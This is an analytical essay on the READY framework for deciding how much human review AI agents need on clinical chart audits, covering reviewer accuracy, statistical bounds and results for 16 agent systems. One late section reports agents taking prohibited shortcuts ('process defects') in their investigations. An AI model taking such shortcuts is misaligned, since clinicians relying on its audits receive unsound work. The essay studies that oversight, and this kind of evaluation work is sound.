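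The problem also occurs outside medicine. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors, while objecting to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. They also rarely revised their own ratings, even though they often seemed to recognise that the AI's were wrong. Reviewers can notice a problem without correcting it, and READY's success rate depends on them doing both.

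An older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how far reviewers can defer to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that 27 radiologists first saw ten accurate suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers deliberately built trust before testing it, so these figures are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens.

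According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. That is a concern for clinical audits, because checking a verdict properly may mean searching a patient's entire record.

### When reviewers ignore good advice

Reviewers can also fail by trusting the AI too little. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had 101 US physicians write treatment plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 (one of the systems in the READY study), and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their scores, but they often left out useful suggestions and still scored below many AI systems working alone. The researchers calculated that adding the missing suggestions would have made the combined plans better than either the physicians' or the AI's.

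*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a result from Rajpurkar's team that may be the most relevant to READY. In a randomised study of 227 radiologists, AI assistance did not improve the reading of chest X-rays on average, because the radiologists gave its output too little weight. Assistance worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI recommendations made performance worse. READY's policy sends reviewers exactly the cases on which the agent is least confident. Rajpurkar proposes letting the AI handle the cases it is confident about and having clinicians handle the rest, with AI assistance only when they are unsure themselves.

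### Studies in which people and AI did well together

Some evidence is much more favourable. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration in a randomised trial of 70 physicians. The model summarised where it and the physician agreed and differed, and commented on each. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they could use the AI from the start. The AI alone scored higher still, though the difference was not statistically significant.

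The closest match to clinical auditing is a randomised study by Guido and colleagues on screening cancer patients for clinical trials. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, people working with AI were as accurate as people reviewing charts by hand, and much faster. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* cites another study in which manual feedback raised performance from 88.0% to 92.7%.

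Human review can also remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of almost 90% and more than READY's assumption requires. But a doctor checking a dictated note already knows what it should say, while an auditor reading an unfamiliar record does not. The paper also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot. In a clinical audit, an omission could be a laboratory result the agent never looked up.

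Physicians may defer to AI less in everyday practice than in experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, which found no detectable difference between physicians' notes on patients who had used the chatbot beforehand and their notes on those who hadn't. The researchers take this as evidence that physicians didn't simply copy the AI's assessments. It could also mean that physicians paid the assessments little attention.

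Broader reviews agree that AI usually helps people, but they are less encouraging about whether people improve on the AI. Most of the 140 studies covered by *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found benefits, which depended on factors such as training and how well the AI suited the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Chatrath and colleagues cite this result.

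Given this average, we can't assume that a reviewer with an agent's report will do at least as well as the reviewer alone. There could still be gains from READY's approach, which divides the cases between agent and reviewer instead of having both work on every case. In a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, which *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* also summarises, teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the work to the other, as happens under the case study's policy.

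None of these experiments measures how often clinicians reach the right verdict on audits that a particular agent escalates, which is the number needed for READY. Together, they suggest that 90% is optimistic for reviewers who mainly read the agent's report, and more plausible for those who investigate the record themselves and have enough time.

### The researchers' reply

Chatrath and colleagues treat the 90% as an assumption. They describe every qualification as conditional on it, publish the break-even rates, and let an organisation substitute its own figure without rerunning the agents. They also call for future evaluations to measure how effective reviewers are, how long they take and what kinds of changes they make.

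This is a good defence of the framework, which can use measured review results as easily as assumed ones, but a weaker defence of the case study's specific review rates, because an organisation that has never measured its reviewers has no better figure to use. The launch post mentions the 90% only when discussing the ceiling, and compares Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 without mentioning it.

### What it would take to measure the reviewer

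The direct approach is to have people review every held-out case that the policy escalates. Reliability is then the share of cases that end up right, and no part of the calculation has to be assumed.

Sonnet 5's policy requires 111 reviews, which cost about $2,800 at $25 each. All 16 systems at the 76% target require about 2,500 reviews, which cost about $63,000. The price per review may be too low, since physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent 10 to 12 minutes on each written case and didn't have to search a hospital record.

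An organisation could instead measure its reviewers' success rate in a separate study and use that in the formula. READY recommends using the lower confidence bound of the measured rate, to allow for chance. If reviewers got 100 of 111 cases right, the bound would be about 84%, well above Sonnet 5's break-even rate. GPT-5.6 Luna's policy needs 89.0%. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, it would take roughly 2,400 reviews to show that they exceed that rate.

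The reviewers would have to work as they would in practice, on cases the agent actually escalated and with access to the full record. Hiding the agent's verdict from a randomly chosen half of the reviewers would show whether seeing it helps or hurts. The study should also count the errors reviewers fix separately from the correct answers they change to wrong ones, since very different combinations of the two can produce the same success rate, and another agent would escalate a different mix of cases.

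One reviewer per case would not be enough. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), three reviewers with PhD-level statistical training judged each of 40 AI-written data analyses for major errors. Their agreement was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When reviewers disagree this much, a success rate measured with one or two of them might not apply to their colleagues.

The study would also need reference verdicts from clinicians who had searched the records independently. With the existing verdicts, a reviewer who correctly disagreed with a wrong one would be scored as wrong, and wrong verdicts may be especially common among the difficult cases that agents escalate.

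Finally, the measurement would need to be repeated, because a reviewer who is right nine times in ten when an agent is first deployed may be less accurate a few years later. Medical Economics reports that physicians' skills may erode as they rely more on AI, and researchers have already documented this among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

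## How READY tests an oversight policy on unseen cases

If an organisation tries many confidence thresholds on the same cases and keeps the one that needs the least review while appearing to reach its reliability target, that threshold will probably do worse on new cases. Suppose the target is 76% and a policy is truly 75% reliable. In a sample of 375 cases, chance alone typically moves measured reliability by about two percentage points either way, so the policy has almost a one-in-three chance of appearing to reach the target. If it does, the organisation picks it over stricter thresholds because it needs less review. The organisation rejects policies that chance makes look worse, so the measured reliability of the policy it picks tends to be higher than the policy's reliability on new cases.

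This problem would exist even if an agent's confidence were highly informative. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how informative confidence scores are from how risky a threshold is after someone has chosen it on a limited sample.

### The split and the selection margin

Chatrath and colleagues divided the 750 cases once, at random, into 375 development and 375 held-out cases. They used the same split for all 16 systems, so no system had an easier test than another. The two halves have a similar mix of verdicts, with 172 Yes cases in the development half and 180 in the held-out half.

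For each system and reliability target Y, the procedure is as follows:

1. Estimate the reliability of every available threshold on the development cases, assuming that reviewers are right 90% of the time.
2. Choose the threshold with the least review among those with an estimate of at least Y + 0.05. The extra 0.05 is the selection margin.
3. Freeze that threshold and apply it to the held-out cases.
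4. Calculate a 95% lower confidence bound on reliability. The policy qualifies if the bound is at least Y.

If the policy fails, the organisation can't adjust the threshold and try again on the same held-out cases. It needs new ones.

With the margin, 95% of the 496 policies in the study qualified. Without it, only 46% would have.

The margin makes such a difference because the final test is stricter than the search. On 375 cases, the lower bound is typically about three points below the estimate, so a policy needs a held-out estimate of about 79% to qualify at 76%. Without a margin, the search would accept a policy with a development estimate of exactly 76%. By a rough calculation, such a policy has about a one-in-ten chance of qualifying, compared with about three in four for a policy with a development estimate of 81%.

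The actual pass rates are higher partly because most agents use few distinct confidence values, so the search often has to use a threshold that overshoots its goal. The 95% also includes some policies that can't fail because they send every case to review.

### How GLM-5.2 failed at the 76% target

READY calculates its bound only on the answers that skip review, because only those provide evidence about the agent. It uses the *Clopper–Pearson* method, which finds the lowest true accuracy that would still produce a result this good at least 5% of the time. The method is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution instead of approximating it with a bell curve. *SIFT* (2026), which uses similar bounds to check the reasoning of language models, points out that a bound based on the bell curve doesn't provide a guarantee for small samples.

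If p_low is the Clopper–Pearson bound on the accuracy of the accepted answers, the bound on reliability is:

R_low = (share accepted × p_low) + (share reviewed × 0.90)

GLM-5.2 was the only one of the 16 systems to fail at 76%. The counts below are derived from the paper's rounded percentages.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cases sent to review | 41 of 375 (10.9%) |
| Answers accepted without review | 334 |
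| Accepted answers that were right | about 249 (74.6%) |
| Reviewed cases assumed to end up right | 41 × 0.90 = 36.9 |
| Estimated reliability | (249 + 36.9) / 375 = 76.2% |
| Lower bound on the accuracy of accepted answers | about 70.3% |
| Lower bound on reliability | 72.5% |

The estimate is just above the target, but the bound is 3.5 points below it. To qualify with this much review, GLM-5.2 would have needed about 262 right answers among the 334, 13 more than it got.

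This policy would have failed even with perfect reviewers. If they had resolved all 41 of their cases correctly, the bound would still have been just under 74%, because the other 334 answers were never sent to them.

On the development cases, the same threshold had an estimated reliability of at least 81%, or the search wouldn't have chosen it. The drop reflects GLM-5.2's lower autonomous accuracy on the held-out half, about 71.5% compared with 75.7% on the development half. A gap this large between two random halves is not unusual. The development cases made GLM-5.2 look better than it was, and the held-out test prevented an organisation from relying on that result.

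Chatrath and colleagues calculate that GLM-5.2 would have needed a margin of at least 7.5 points to qualify, which would have raised its review rate to 32.0%. They note that this rate is higher than Opus 5 or GPT-5.5 needed. The comparison is a little unfair because those two systems had a smaller margin.

GLM-5.2 failed at the 76% target but qualified at 80%. The higher target required a stricter threshold, which sent 37.6% of cases to review and had a lower bound of 81.6%. The failure at 76% therefore means that READY's chosen policy for that target didn't pass, not that GLM-5.2 can't reach 76% with a reviewer's help.

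### Passing by reviewing everything

Gemini 3.1 Pro uses only a few confidence values, and no threshold short of full review reached 81% on the development cases. Its policy at the 76% target therefore sends all 375 held-out cases to the reviewer.

With no accepted answers, there is nothing to estimate, so the formula's 90% reliability and 90% lower bound both come directly from the assumption about reviewers. An agent that returned blank reports would have passed for the same reason.

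Chatrath and colleagues label this result "not a deployment" and recommend comparing systems by review rate. Listing only which systems qualified would be misleading, because it would put Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of GLM-5.2 even though Gemini's pass reflects only the assumed performance of the reviewer.

### Does every system need full review at 85%?

In the launch post, Xue and colleagues report that every system "is driven to full human review by a target of about 85%". The paper makes the slightly weaker claim that every system needs review on more than 90% of cases at that target. In its sensitivity analysis, at least one policy met the 85% target without full review.

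Much of this result comes from the selection margin. For a target of 85%, the search requires an estimate of at least 90% on the development cases, which is exactly the assumed success rate of the reviewers. A policy that accepts some answers can only reach 90% if those answers are themselves at least 90% accurate. Apart from perhaps a few of an agent's most confident answers, none were. (The paper states elsewhere that accepted answers were less than 90% accurate at every level observed, which is hard to reconcile with even one exception.)

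The held-out results show that much less review can be enough. Sonnet 5's policy for the 80% target sent 41.6% of cases to review. Its estimated reliability was 88.1%, with a lower bound of 85.6%, so it would have qualified for an 85% target if someone had specified it for that target in advance.

But an organisation can't adopt the policy for that target on this evidence, because choosing it for its good held-out result would repeat the mistake that the split is meant to prevent. The organisation would need to freeze the threshold and test it on new cases. Even if the policy's true reliability is 88.1%, it would have only about a 60% chance of qualifying at 85% on another 375 cases, and its true reliability may well be lower.

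The 85% limit therefore reflects the procedure as much as the agents. READY's general method doesn't require a margin of 0.05, so an organisation with a high target could choose a smaller margin before testing and accept a greater risk of failure. It could also collect more cases. Having four times as many in each half would halve the gap between the estimate and the bound, so a smaller margin would be enough.

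*SIFT* describes an alternative that needs neither a split nor a margin. For K possible thresholds, the method calculates a stricter bound for each, with an error probability of 5%/K instead of 5%. All K bounds then hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the organisation can safely pick whichever threshold it prefers.

With this approach, READY could use all 750 cases both to choose a policy and to test it. Even with 101 thresholds, one for each whole percentage from 0 to 100, a policy like Sonnet 5's would need an estimate of only about 88% to qualify at 85%. This would leave some room for partial review, which the current procedure almost rules out.

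### Treating the review rate as fixed

In another sample of 375 cases, a slightly different number would go to review. The general method that Chatrath and colleagues describe accounts for this variation, but the published bounds treat the observed number as fixed.

In principle, this makes the bounds too high. With a constant reviewer success rate, the variance of the outcome per case is:

c·a(1 − a) + c(1 − c)(a_h − a)²

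Here c is the share of answers accepted, a is their accuracy and a_h is the reviewer's success rate. The published calculation includes the first term but not the second. For Sonnet 5 at the 76% target, the first term is 0.096 and the second is 0.0008, so adding the second would lower the bound by about 0.01 percentage points.

The second term is small because a case is about as likely to get a right answer whether Sonnet 5's answer is accepted or the case goes to review. Sonnet 5 is right on 84% of accepted answers, and the assumed reviewer is right on 90% of the rest. Sending ten more cases to review would add less than one right answer on average.

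The effect is largest when accepted answers are much less accurate than the reviewer. GPT-5.6 Luna passed the 76% target by the narrowest margin, and its bound would fall from 76.4% to about 76.3%. Every system that qualified at this target would still qualify.

The choice of method can matter more than this. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that works for any outcomes between 0 and 1, would subtract 6.3 points from every estimate. GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax M3 would then fail. READY allows any valid method, but the organisation must choose it before seeing the results.

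### New patients but the same 25 questions

Each half of the data contains about 15 cases from each of the same 25 scenarios. The test therefore shows whether a threshold works on new cases from the scenarios the researchers used to choose it, but not whether it works on new scenarios.

This would be fine for a hospital that planned to use exactly these 25 audits in equal numbers, but performance varies a lot between audits. In the CliniCARE paper, Chatrath and colleagues report that Sonnet 5 was right on 97% of the cases about overdose patients and 47% of those about pneumonia severity. A hospital that added a 26th audit would have little idea where in that range the model's accuracy on it would fall.

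The published bounds also treat the 375 cases as independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains why this assumption fails when test questions come in groups. If cases within a group tend to succeed or fail together, each extra case from that group adds less information than a case from a new group. READY's rules require calculating the bound by group when cases cluster by patient, customer or site, but the case study doesn't calculate it by scenario.

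A standard formula from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026) attributes to Kish, gives a sense of the size of the problem:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. If ρ is 0, the cases are effectively independent. If ρ is 1, all the cases in a group have the same outcome, so 15 cases from one group give no more information than a single case. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

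The published accuracy figures for each scenario imply a ρ of about 0.08 for Sonnet 5 and 0.12 for GPT-5.6 Luna. With 15 cases per scenario, the results at the 76% target would change roughly as follows.

| | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Design effect | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Equivalent number of independent cases | 177 | 140 |
| Published lower bound | 82.6% | 76.4% |
| Adjusted lower bound | about 81% | about 74% |

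Sonnet 5 would still qualify comfortably and GPT-5.6 Luna would fail.

This is only an illustration, because the correlations come from the agents' accuracy on all cases before any review. If reviewers are right 90% of the time on every question, review would reduce the differences between scenarios, and the adjustment would be smaller. But 25 groups are too few for the usual corrections to be reliable. *GYROval* gives about 50 as a common minimum, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found no readily available conventional method suited to small, clustered tests.

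The researchers chose the 25 scenarios to cover a range of medical specialties and reasoning skills, rather than drawing them at random from all possible audits. The results therefore can't provide a statistical guarantee about the next question a hospital asks.

A more direct test would be to choose thresholds on about half of the scenarios and try them on the rest. The researchers could do this with the runs they have already saved. The result would be imprecise, with only 12 or 13 scenarios in each half, but it would measure how well a threshold transfers to unfamiliar questions.

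Running the agents three times on each of 375 cases would still provide evidence about only 375 cases, so READY's rules require keeping repeated runs of a case together.

### Sixteen separate claims

Each result at the 76% target is a separate claim with its own 5% risk of error. If all 16 systems were slightly below the target and their results were independent, there would be a 56% chance that at least one would qualify by luck. The systems worked on the same cases, so their results are partly correlated, and the true chance would be lower but still well above 5%.

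Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that each of their claims covers one policy and one target, and that joint claims need a different procedure. One option is Holm's correction, which *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies to sets of comparisons. The correction tests the strongest result against a threshold of 5%/16, the next against 5%/15, and so on until one fails. Based on counts derived from the rounded figures, GPT-5.6 Luna would lose its pass and the other 14 systems would keep theirs.

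This matters most to an organisation that tests many systems to decide which one to buy. If it picks whichever system qualified with the least review, it is using the held-out cases to choose, and the winner is again likely to have been lucky. It should correct for the number of systems it tested or retest the winner on new cases.

Of the 496 policies, 469 (95%) passed. That rate describes how often the procedure led to a pass, and doesn't mean that all 469 passes are jointly reliable. Many of them aren't separate results, because a system with few confidence values often has the same policy at several neighbouring targets.

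### What a pass covers

The launch post calls a successful result "certified", but the paper says that a pass does not certify an agent universally. A pass applies to one version of the model and its harness, with particular tools, on one workflow and one population of cases, under the stated assumption about reviewers.

All the records in the case study come from one academic medical centre, and the researchers sought a balance of likely Yes, No and indeterminate cases. They warn that this mix doesn't reflect how common each outcome is in practice.

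A different mix of cases could change the results. In the benchmark, 20% of cases have an indeterminate reference verdict. If 40% of a hospital's cases did, and the agents' accuracy on each type of case stayed the same, autonomous accuracy would fall from 66% to about 59% for MiniMax M3 and from 74% to about 71% for Sonnet 5. The review rate needed to reach a given target would probably rise, and by more for MiniMax M3.

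A new target or a new assumption about reviewers or costs only requires recalculating the profile from the saved runs. A new success rule requires rescoring those runs, and a new agent system or population of cases requires running the agent again.

Recalculating a policy for a new target is easy, but the test is no longer fair if a hospital changes its target because of the held-out results. For example, GLM-5.2's failed policy had a lower bound of 72.5%, so a hospital might be tempted to lower its target to 72% and declare success. If a hospital instead raises its target because a regulator requires it to, it can apply the same selection rule to the development cases and check the new policy on the held-out ones.

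Rescoring can also change which policy the search selects. When Chatrath and colleagues counted process defects as failures, GLM-5.2 had fewer correct answers, so the search selected a much stricter threshold at the 76% target. The review rate rose from 10.9% to 44.8%, and GLM-5.2 went from failing to qualifying.

Any material change to the agent requires a new run, even when the change appears harmless. In the CliniCARE paper, Chatrath and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro in three different harnesses on 148 cases. Its accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 66.9%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But in a sample that small, a real difference of several points could easily go undetected. The review rate also depends on how well DeepSeek's confidence picks out its errors, and the comparison didn't examine whether the harness changed that. The amount of text the model generated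 varied by a factor of 4.3 across the harnesses, so changing the harness could also substantially change the cost of a run.

Some changes happen without anyone deciding to make them, such as a gradual shift in the kinds of patients a hospital treats. Chatrath and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring after deployment, but their work does not cover how to design that monitoring or when to requalify.

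Monitoring is harder than the original test because new cases have no reference verdicts. A hospital would have to send reviewers a random sample of accepted answers, in addition to the answers the policy already sends them. If 84% of the accepted answers were right, checking 100 of them would measure their accuracy to within about seven percentage points. The hospital could then detect a collapse in accuracy, but not a decline of two or three points, which could put a system that had narrowly qualified below its target.

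## What the comparison of 16 agent systems found

In the clinical-audit study, 15 of the 16 agent systems qualified at a reliability target of 76%. Those 15 sent between 21.3% and 100% of cases to a reviewer. The table shows nine of the systems. The accuracy figures come from the 375 development cases. The other figures come from the 375 held-out cases and assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time.

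| System | Accuracy alone | Review rate | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Qualified at 76%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| MiniMax M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
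| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 65.9% | 67.7% | 86.0% | 83.7% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only by reviewing everything |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 needed the least review of the systems that qualified. They differ by four cases out of 375, too few to rank one above the other.

### A modest target

The 76% target is barely above 75.7%, the best accuracy any system achieved alone on the development cases. On the held-out cases, GPT-5.5 was right 76.5% of the time without review, according to Chatrath and colleagues' breakdown by verdict. It still had to send 80 cases to a reviewer, which raised its estimated reliability to 84.3%. Much of that review was needed to demonstrate 76% reliability with statistical confidence after a five-point selection margin. To qualify without review, a system would have to be right on about 80%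 of the held-out cases.

Small changes in the target have a large effect on the amount of review.

| System | Review rate at 71% | At 76% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.8% | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.9% | 21.3% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.1% (fails) | 10.9% (fails) | 37.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 29.1% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 38.4% | 38.4% | 100% |
| Average of all 16 | 24.1% | 41.8% | 64.1% |

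Raising the target from 71% to 80% adds 40 percentage points to the average review rate. At 71%, Opus 5 sends only three of 375 cases to a reviewer. At 80%, all 16 systems qualify, but the three Gemini models do so only by sending every case to a reviewer.

Many systems keep the same review rate across several targets, then jump to their next available threshold. Kimi's policy for the 76% target was already strict enough for 80%. Gemini 3.6 Flash had no stricter threshold that was sufficient, so it needed full review.

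### Accuracy is still a useful guide

Chatrath and colleagues tested the idea that autonomous accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful an agent is in deployment. The results support this, since systems with the same accuracy can differ by almost 30 points in review rate. But accuracy is more informative than the launch post suggests.

Of the 16 systems, 14 qualified at 76% with only part of their work reviewed. Among these 14, the correlation between accuracy and review rate is −0.81, so more accurate systems generally needed much less review. AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its correlation with review rate is 0.14, but it should be negative if better ranking reduced review.

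Gaps between the available thresholds add noise to results at a single target. A second check uses the least review at which each system's estimated reliability on the held-out cases reaches 85%, without a selection margin or confidence bound. Fifteen of the 16 systems can reach 85% without full review. Among those 15, the amount of review needed has a correlation of −0.70 with accuracy and −0.19 with AUROC. Better ranking now goes with less review, as expected, but accuracy is still the better guide to how much review a system needs.

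Some of this follows automatically, because a more accurate agent starts closer to the target. Fifteen systems are also too few to rule out a moderate effect of ranking. Still, a buyer would have learned more about these systems from accuracy than from ranking.

### Sonnet 5 against GPT-5.4

In the paper's main example, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate on the development cases. But at the 76% target, Sonnet 5 sends 29.6% of cases to review and GPT-5.4 sends 39.2%, so GPT-5.4 needs about a third more human work and ends up slightly less reliable.

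Xue and colleagues call this result a case of "opposite deployment verdicts" in the launch post, although both systems qualify. The outcomes are opposite at the 71% target, where the two systems send almost the same share of cases to review, but Sonnet 5 passes and GPT-5.4 fails.

The difference between the two systems varies a great deal with the conditions.

| Condition | Sonnet 5 review rate | GPT-5.4 review rate | Difference (points) |
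|---|---|---|---|
| 76% target, as published | 29.6% | 39.2% | 9.6 |
| 71% target | 12.0% | 12.5% (fails) | 0.5 |
| 80% target | 41.6% | 59.2% | 17.6 |
| 76% target, reviewers right 80% of the time | 41.6% | 68.8% | 27.2 |
| 76% target, reviewers right 85% of the time | 29.6% | 49.9% | 20.3 |
| 76% target, reviewers right 95% of the time | 25.6% | 29.3% | 3.7 |
| 76% target, reviewers always right | 25.6% | 27.2% | 1.6 |
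| Least review for an estimate of 80% | 12.0% | 29.3% | 17.3 |
| Least review for an estimate of 85% | 29.6% | 59.2% | 29.6 |

Sonnet 5 needs less review in every row, which is fairly good evidence that it is the better choice for these audits. But all nine rows use the same cases and runs, so they are not independent evidence.

The size of the difference is much less certain, and the published review rates have no margins of error. With a different random split of the cases, either system could have ended up with a neighbouring threshold. Among GPT-5.4's other published thresholds, one sends 29.3% of cases to review, which would have eliminated the difference at the 76% target, and another sends 49.9%, which would have doubled it. The researchers could measure this uncertainty by repeating the split many times on the runs they already saved.

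### The two systems were not equally accurate on the held-out cases

Chatrath and colleagues chose this pair using the development cases, before they looked at the held-out results, so they could not search those results for the most striking pair. The two systems were equally accurate on the development cases but not on the held-out cases.

| Cases | Sonnet 5 accuracy | GPT-5.4 accuracy | Difference (points) |
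|---|---|---|---|
| Development (375) | 72.5% | 72.8% | −0.3 |
| Held-out (375) | 75.2% | 69.3% | 5.9 |
| All 750 | 73.9% | 71.1% | 2.8 |

The paper describes the two systems as essentially tied on a capability leaderboard, but Sonnet 5 would lead by almost three points on one based on all 750 cases. Chance could account for that lead, so the two may still be equally good. However, the reliability figures come from the held-out half, where the two were not equally accurate.

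The published review rates remain valid despite this. The researchers chose both thresholds on the development half, where accuracy was equal, so the difference in ranking led to a stricter threshold for GPT-5.4. But the same issue changes how to read the last two rows of the earlier table, which use only held-out results. If reviewers checked cases at random, reaching 80% reliability would require reviewing 32% of cases for Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.4, purely because Sonnet 5 was more accurate. That 19-point difference is slightly larger than the actual one. At 85% reliability, random review would produce a 10-point difference, about a third of the actual one.

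Sonnet 5's confidence also seems more useful. When reviewers check about 40% of the held-out cases, they see 69% of Sonnet 5's errors and 57% of GPT-5.4's. So the example probably reflects both better accuracy and better ranking, though Chatrath and colleagues attribute it to ranking alone.

In Scale Labs' calculator, at an 85% target and $25 per review, GPT-5.4 costs $15.16 per case, compared with $9.72 for Sonnet 5.

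### Other pairs with equal accuracy

Sixteen systems form 120 pairs, so one pair can illustrate an effect but can't show how common it is. In seven pairs, the two systems' scores on the development cases differ by at most one right answer out of 375. Two of these pairs include GLM-5.2, which failed at 76%. The table shows the other five. In each pair, the system whose confidence ranks its answers better is listed first.

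| Pair | AUROC | Review at 76% | Review at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 / GPT-5.4 | 0.681 / 0.601 | 29.6% / 39.2% | 41.6% / 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol / GPT-5.4 | 0.640 / 0.601 | 32.5% / 39.2% | 44.5% / 59.2% |
| Opus 5 / GPT-5.5 | 0.680 / 0.652 | 22.4% / 21.3% | 37.9% / 38.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro / V4 Flash | 0.664 / 0.602 | 44.0% / 37.1% | 68.5% / 84.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus / MiniMax M3 | 0.711 / 0.676 | 61.9% / 33.9% | 61.9% / 61.1% |

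At the 76% target, the system with the better ranking needed less review in only two of the five pairs, and GPT-5.4 was the weaker system in both. At 80%, the system with the better ranking needed clearly less review in three pairs and about the same in the other two. Better ranking seems to reduce review, but a buyer can't count on that at any particular target.

### Why Qwen needed more review than MiniMax

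Chatrath and colleagues themselves report the last pair as a counterexample. Qwen and MiniMax are equally accurate on the development cases, and Qwen has the better AUROC and AURC. Yet at the 76% target, Qwen sends 232 of the 375 held-out cases to review, compared with 127 for MiniMax.

The researchers attribute this to Qwen's available thresholds, which overshoot the target. One sends 31.5% of cases to review, which was not enough to reach the required 81% on the development cases. The next appears to send 61.9%, because many answers share the same stated confidence. Qwen uses about as many different confidence values as MiniMax (18 and 19 on the held-out cases), so the problem is how its answers are distributed among them.

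With the extra review, Qwen and its reviewers get about 328 cases right, compared with 303 for MiniMax. At $25 per review, each additional right answer costs a little over $100. An organisation that needs only 76% accuracy has no use for the additional right answers, but one that needs 80% would have to review about 61% of MiniMax's cases too.

Overshoot explains only part of the difference. When reviewers check about 61% of cases, the two systems are almost equally reliable, at 87.4% for Qwen and 87.2% for MiniMax. When they check about a third, MiniMax reaches 80.9% and Qwen stays below 80%. Qwen's better ranking on the development cases thus gave it no visible advantage on the held-out cases, where MiniMax was also about one point more accurate.

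The difference in review between Qwen and MiniMax nearly disappears under a different oversight policy, the control policy that sends every indeterminate verdict to a reviewer. At the 76% target, Qwen then needs 38.9% review and MiniMax needs 39.2%, and both still qualify. Under the same policy, Sonnet 5 still needs less review than GPT-5.4, at 21.1% compared with 31.2%. A system's rank by review rate therefore depends partly on how well it suits the particular policy.

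### What happens when prohibited shortcuts count as failures

The results so far depend only on the verdict. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the test with new thresholds chosen under the stricter rule, which counts any run with a process defect as a failure. The average review rate across all 31 targets in the study rose from 53.0% to 69.8%.

| System | Review at 76%, verdict only | Review at 76%, verdict and no defect |
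|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.3% | 35.7% |
| Opus 5 | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 46.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| MiniMax M3 | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.1% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 38.4% | 100% |

The two Gemini Flash systems go from moderate review to full review. Their accuracy on the development cases falls to 58.7% under the stricter rule, and because each has only five confidence values, no threshold offsets the drop.

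Qwen's review rate doesn't change, because its original policy still qualifies after its estimated reliability drops from 87.4% to 81.5%. MiniMax had little margin above the required reliability, so its review rate more than doubles. An organisation that cares about defensible investigations would therefore prefer Qwen, although it would choose MiniMax if it considered verdicts alone.

Confidence ranks the answers about equally well under both rules. No system's AUROC changes by more than 0.032, and the order of the systems stays similar, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between the rules. The extra review comes mainly from the larger number of failures.

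These review rates may be too low. The researchers still assume that 90% of reviewed cases succeed, but success now requires a sound investigation as well as the right verdict. If a reviewer corrects the verdict but leaves a prohibited inference in the report, the case would not count as a success. Reaching 90% under this stricter rule would probably take more time per case or better reviewers.

### A contradiction between the text and the table

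When defects count as failures, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 both qualify at the 76% target, with 41.6% and 46.9% of cases reviewed, according to a table in the paper's appendix. Yet in the same appendix, Chatrath and colleagues write that this pair, which they use in their main comparison, "collapses to two undeployable systems" under that rule. They conclude that this strengthens the comparison.

The table is more likely to be right than the text. Its lower bounds for the two systems are 81.2% and 79.6%, and recalculating them from the review rates and reliability estimates gives the same values. The description in the text fits the two Gemini Flash systems, which the previous sentence discusses. It may be left over from a draft that compared a different pair.

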